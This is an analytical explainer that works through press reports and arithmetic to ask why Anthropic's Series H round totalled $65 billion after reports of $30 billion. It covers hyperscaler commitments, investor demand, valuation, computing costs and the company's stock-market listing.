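Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it raised $65 billion after the press had reported $30 billion. In its May announcement, the company said how it would spend the money but didn't mention an earlier target. The totals probably differ both because the press left out some of the money and because Anthropic sold more shares to meet investor demand. About $15 billion of the extra $35 billion was probably money that hyperscalers had promised earlier and the press hadn't counted. Other investors supplied the remaining $20 billion, and there is good evidence that they were eager to buy. It is less clear why Anthropic agreed to take so much, although it had huge computing bills and a stock-market listing ahead of it.

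### Did the $30 billion leave out the hyperscalers?

If the reported $30 billion contained none of the hyperscalers' earlier commitments, the increase divides like this:

$65 billion − $30 billion = $35 billion = $15 billion of earlier commitments + $20 billion more from other investors

On that assumption, the other investors' money grew by two-thirds, from $30 billion to $50 billion, while the headline total more than doubled.

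No report says outright that the $30 billion excluded the commitments. The best evidence is the Financial Times story of May 14, which Quartz summarised as saying that big technology companies were "not expected to participate". If the newspaper's sources expected nothing from Amazon or Google, their $30 billion can't have included money from either. Two days earlier, a story carried by Bloomberg Law had called the $30 billion "fresh financing". That hints that it excluded the money Google had pledged in April, but only weakly, because journalists call almost any funding round fresh. The first reports of the Series G had also left out money that technology companies had promised.

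Other reports, including the one by Mascarenhas and colleagues, left open whether Amazon and Google would take part, so the $30 billion might have included some of their money. The table shows how that would change the division.

| Earlier commitments already in the $30 billion | Other investors' money in the $30 billion | Extra from earlier commitments | Extra from other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
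| none | $30 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| $5 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | $30 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | none | $35 billion |

The other investors' total ends at $50 billion in every row. The more hyperscaler money the first figure included, the more the other investors must have added later. In the last row, they would have more than tripled their investment in two weeks, which is hard to believe.

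The $5.5 billion of old notes that probably became cheap Series H shares may also account for part of the increase. If Anthropic counted those notes outside the hyperscalers' $15 billion, and the reported $30 billion left them out, the other investors added only $14.5 billion of new money to the reported amount.

The hyperscalers' commitments account for at most 43% of the increase. Amazon's commitment, at least, was also more than an accounting matter, because Amazon could have declined to use its option to buy Series H shares.

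### Was $30 billion only the minimum?

Anthropic may have been prepared to take the other $20 billion from the start. On April 29, TechCrunch's *Sources* cited half a dozen people who said investors had offered Anthropic around $50 billion, and reported an expected total of $40 billion to $50 billion. The New York Times gave its range of $30 billion to $50 billion on May 12, according to tbreak's *Anthropic reportedly seeks funding round that could hit $950 billion valuation*. Bloomberg published "at least $30 billion" the same day. Adding the hyperscalers' $15 billion of earlier commitments to the top of the Times's range gives $65 billion. If this is what happened, Anthropic raised the most it had considered and then included those commitments in the total.

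The later reports don't fit well with the idea that $30 billion was a minimum, although the arithmetic is neat. The Financial Times's sources described agreed terms for $30 billion. Bloomberg's sources said on May 22 that Anthropic "had been targeting" that amount, and people don't usually call a minimum a target.

The $50 billion figure is also ambiguous. TechCrunch first used it for the offers investors had made, so it may show how much they wanted to invest rather than how much Anthropic planned to accept. On May 22, eight days after the Financial Times reported $30 billion, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *‘A pressure cooker ready to explode’* that the company was "reportedly" seeking as much as $50 billion. But the word "reportedly" suggests that Garfinkle was repeating an earlier story.

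A planned range would explain how the round could reach $50 billion of new money, the top of the range, without a new negotiation. Where the round ended within the range depended on how much investors were willing to buy.

### Did investors want more shares than Anthropic was offering?

Nearly every report describes strong demand. Investors approached Anthropic before it had decided to raise money. When it asked for bids at the end of April, it gave them 48 hours to reply, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic potential $900B+ valuation round could happen within two weeks*. The short deadline suggests that Anthropic didn't need to persuade investors.

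After the announcement, Quartz (2026) reported that demand had run "well ahead of the planned raise" and that at least one institution willing to invest up to $5 billion had been unable to get a meeting with Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer. Four investors of that size could have supplied the extra $20 billion. But Quartz names no source and doesn't say whether the institution eventually joined the round.

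Bloomberg's May 22 report is the most direct evidence, because it compares investors' commitments with the company's target. The commitments were already above $30 billion by an unstated amount, so the report supports the claim that demand exceeded the target, but not that it did so by $20 billion.

Garfinkle found similar enthusiasm in the secondary market, where people buy existing shares from their holders instead of new ones from the company. Four industry insiders described explosive demand, and some buyers were wiring hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers without checking that the shares were real. This is weaker evidence about the Series H, because many of those buyers could never have joined the round, and it would take 100,000 of them at $200,000 each to supply $20 billion. Brokers and investors who talk about a shortage of shares may also profit from it.

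TechCrunch reported that some early backers, mainly those who had invested in 2024 or before, were skipping the round. The Korean news site Digital Today, summarising the same story, wrote that they were considering taking their profits when the company went public. These investors already owned shares bought far more cheaply, so skipping the round doesn't mean they thought a $900 billion valuation was too high. Without them, the extra money had to come from newer backers or from firms that had never invested in Anthropic.

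None of these reports gives the total amount that investors asked to invest. It could have been $50 billion, in which case Anthropic accepted almost all of it, or several times that amount.

### Why didn't the price rise?

The pre-money valuation stayed at about $900 billion while the round grew. When buyers want more shares than a company is offering, the company can raise the price, and TechCrunch's sources thought in April that the final valuation might well exceed $900 billion for this reason.

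Anthropic found buyers for another $20 billion of shares at the same price, which is consistent with strong demand. If demand had been weak, it would have had to stop near $30 billion or lower the price.

The lead investors had apparently agreed to a $900 billion valuation by May 14, and a term sheet normally fixes the price before the company knows how much other investors will order. If that fixed the price, the valuation would have been the same whether investors asked for $50 billion of shares or $200 billion, so it doesn't prove that demand was strong. Anthropic could have tried to reopen the terms, but only by renegotiating with its four lead investors shortly before the closing.

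For the same reason, the flat price is poor evidence that demand was disappointing. Strong demand could have raised the price only if Anthropic was still free to charge more in late May.

Anthropic had not yet set the share price for its November stock-market listing when investors placed their orders. It had planned to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $62.5 billion. It instead sold 956 million at $83, plus 147 million under an option that let its banks buy extra shares. Anthropic (2026) reported on November 20 that it had received about $91.6 billion from the offering before fees. Strong demand raised both the price and the number of shares in November, whereas in May probably only the number could easily change.

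### Did Anthropic need the money for computing?

Investor demand made it possible for Anthropic to raise $65 billion, and its most obvious reason to accept the money was the cost of computing. Digital Today reported in April that the company planned to use the round to pay for computing. In the May announcement, Anthropic listed more computing capacity among its planned uses, along with safety research and new products.

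Anthropic was growing fast enough to need the larger round. Its run-rate revenue passed $47 billion in May, and it had told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of June, according to Mascarenhas and colleagues. Later figures support the run rate. First-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion, according to Augment, and *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) puts first-half revenue at $16.3 billion. That leaves about $11.5 billion for April to June, an annual rate of $46 billion. Serving more customers takes more computers, and chief executive Dario Amodei said in May that Anthropic was "working as quickly as possible" to secure them.

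Anthropic had signed several large computing agreements by the time it announced the round. The capacity of the largest data centres is measured in gigawatts of electrical power, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Supplier | Capacity | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | up to 5 gigawatts | more than $100 billion over ten years |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts of Google's TPU chips | not given in the announcement |
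| SpaceX | access to the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres | nearly $45 billion, including $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 |
| Akamai | additional computing capacity | $1.8 billion |

The SpaceX contract costs $15 billion a year. Anthropic's Amazon spending adds at least $10 billion a year if it is spread evenly. A $30 billion round would have covered those two bills for about 14 months, and $65 billion would cover them for about 31. Anthropic also pays part of these bills with revenue from customers.

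The timing weakens this explanation. Anthropic signed the Amazon agreement in April, and the contract under which Broadcom accepts notes instead of chip rent took effect on March 31, according to Rijo. Anthropic was presumably negotiating with SpaceX well before Bloomberg mentioned that contract on May 22. It therefore knew about most of these costs when the Financial Times reported a $30 billion round. The costs gave Anthropic a reason to want a large round, but they don't explain why the total changed in the following two weeks.

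Anthropic also did not need the extra money immediately. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in the October filing would still have been about $96 billion without the extra $35 billion.

It is a little unfair, however, to judge the decision by October's figures, because Anthropic's future costs looked higher in May. Roytburg reported that the company did not expect to be cash-flow positive until 2028, a date it had postponed earlier in the year as computing and training costs rose. Augment reported a projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, but also a warning to investors that later quarters might not be profitable as computing bills came due. Mowshowitz put the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, far more than either version of the round could cover.

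Anthropic could also get chips without selling shares. Besides the arrangement with Broadcom, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Such deals reduce how much Anthropic needs to raise from investors, though lenders are probably more willing to finance chips for a company with a lot of cash.

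### Did Anthropic want a reserve before going public?

On June 1, four days after announcing the Series H, Anthropic (2026) said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a stock-market listing. Companies normally spend months preparing such a document, so Anthropic was almost certainly working on it while raising the money. TechCrunch's sources had already said that this could be the last private round and that Anthropic was finding it hard to resist pressure to raise more.

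A large cash reserve would have protected Anthropic if its listing was delayed and let it wait for a good moment to sell shares. Anthropic said its confidential filing gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, cautioned that many confidential filings "go nowhere at all" and that Anthropic might list that summer, that autumn or never. Anthropic (2026) filed publicly on October 26, almost five months after the confidential filing, and still hadn't set a price or a number of shares.

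But a planned listing is also a reason to raise less. If Anthropic had been confident of going public within months at a higher price, it could have held back some shares to sell then. Adjusted for the stock split, the November price was 41% above the Series H price, so the shares that sold for $20 billion in May would have brought in about $28 billion in November, though nobody knew that in May. The June filing therefore supports the idea of a reserve only if Anthropic had real doubts about when, or at what price, it could list.

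Anthropic didn't end up needing the protection. It received about $117.6 billion in November, including $26 billion from a separate sale of shares to seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

The listing may have mattered more to the investors, because a final private round is their last chance to buy shares before the public can. That would help explain why so many wanted to join.

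### Which explanations fit together?

All four explanations can be true at once. Anthropic may have agreed terms with its lead investors for $30 billion of new money, with the option to raise as much as $50 billion. Other investors then ordered enough to reach that limit at the agreed price. Anthropic accepted because computing was expensive and the listing was uncertain, and it counted the hyperscalers' $15 billion in the announced total. This account fits every main figure in the reports, though no source describes the whole sequence.

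The explanations conflict on two points. If $30 billion was a target, demand pushed the round well past what Anthropic had planned, but if it was a minimum, demand only determined where in the range the round ended. The explanations also conflict over how much of the increase came from hyperscalers and how much from other investors. Each dollar of hyperscaler money already counted in the $30 billion means other investors must have supplied one more dollar of the increase.

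Anthropic's need for money is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because its computing contracts and plan to go public would have explained a $40 billion or $80 billion round just as well. Investors' orders better explain the timing, because Anthropic was still collecting them in the second half of May. As far as Bloomberg could tell, the hyperscalers' part in the round was also unsettled then.
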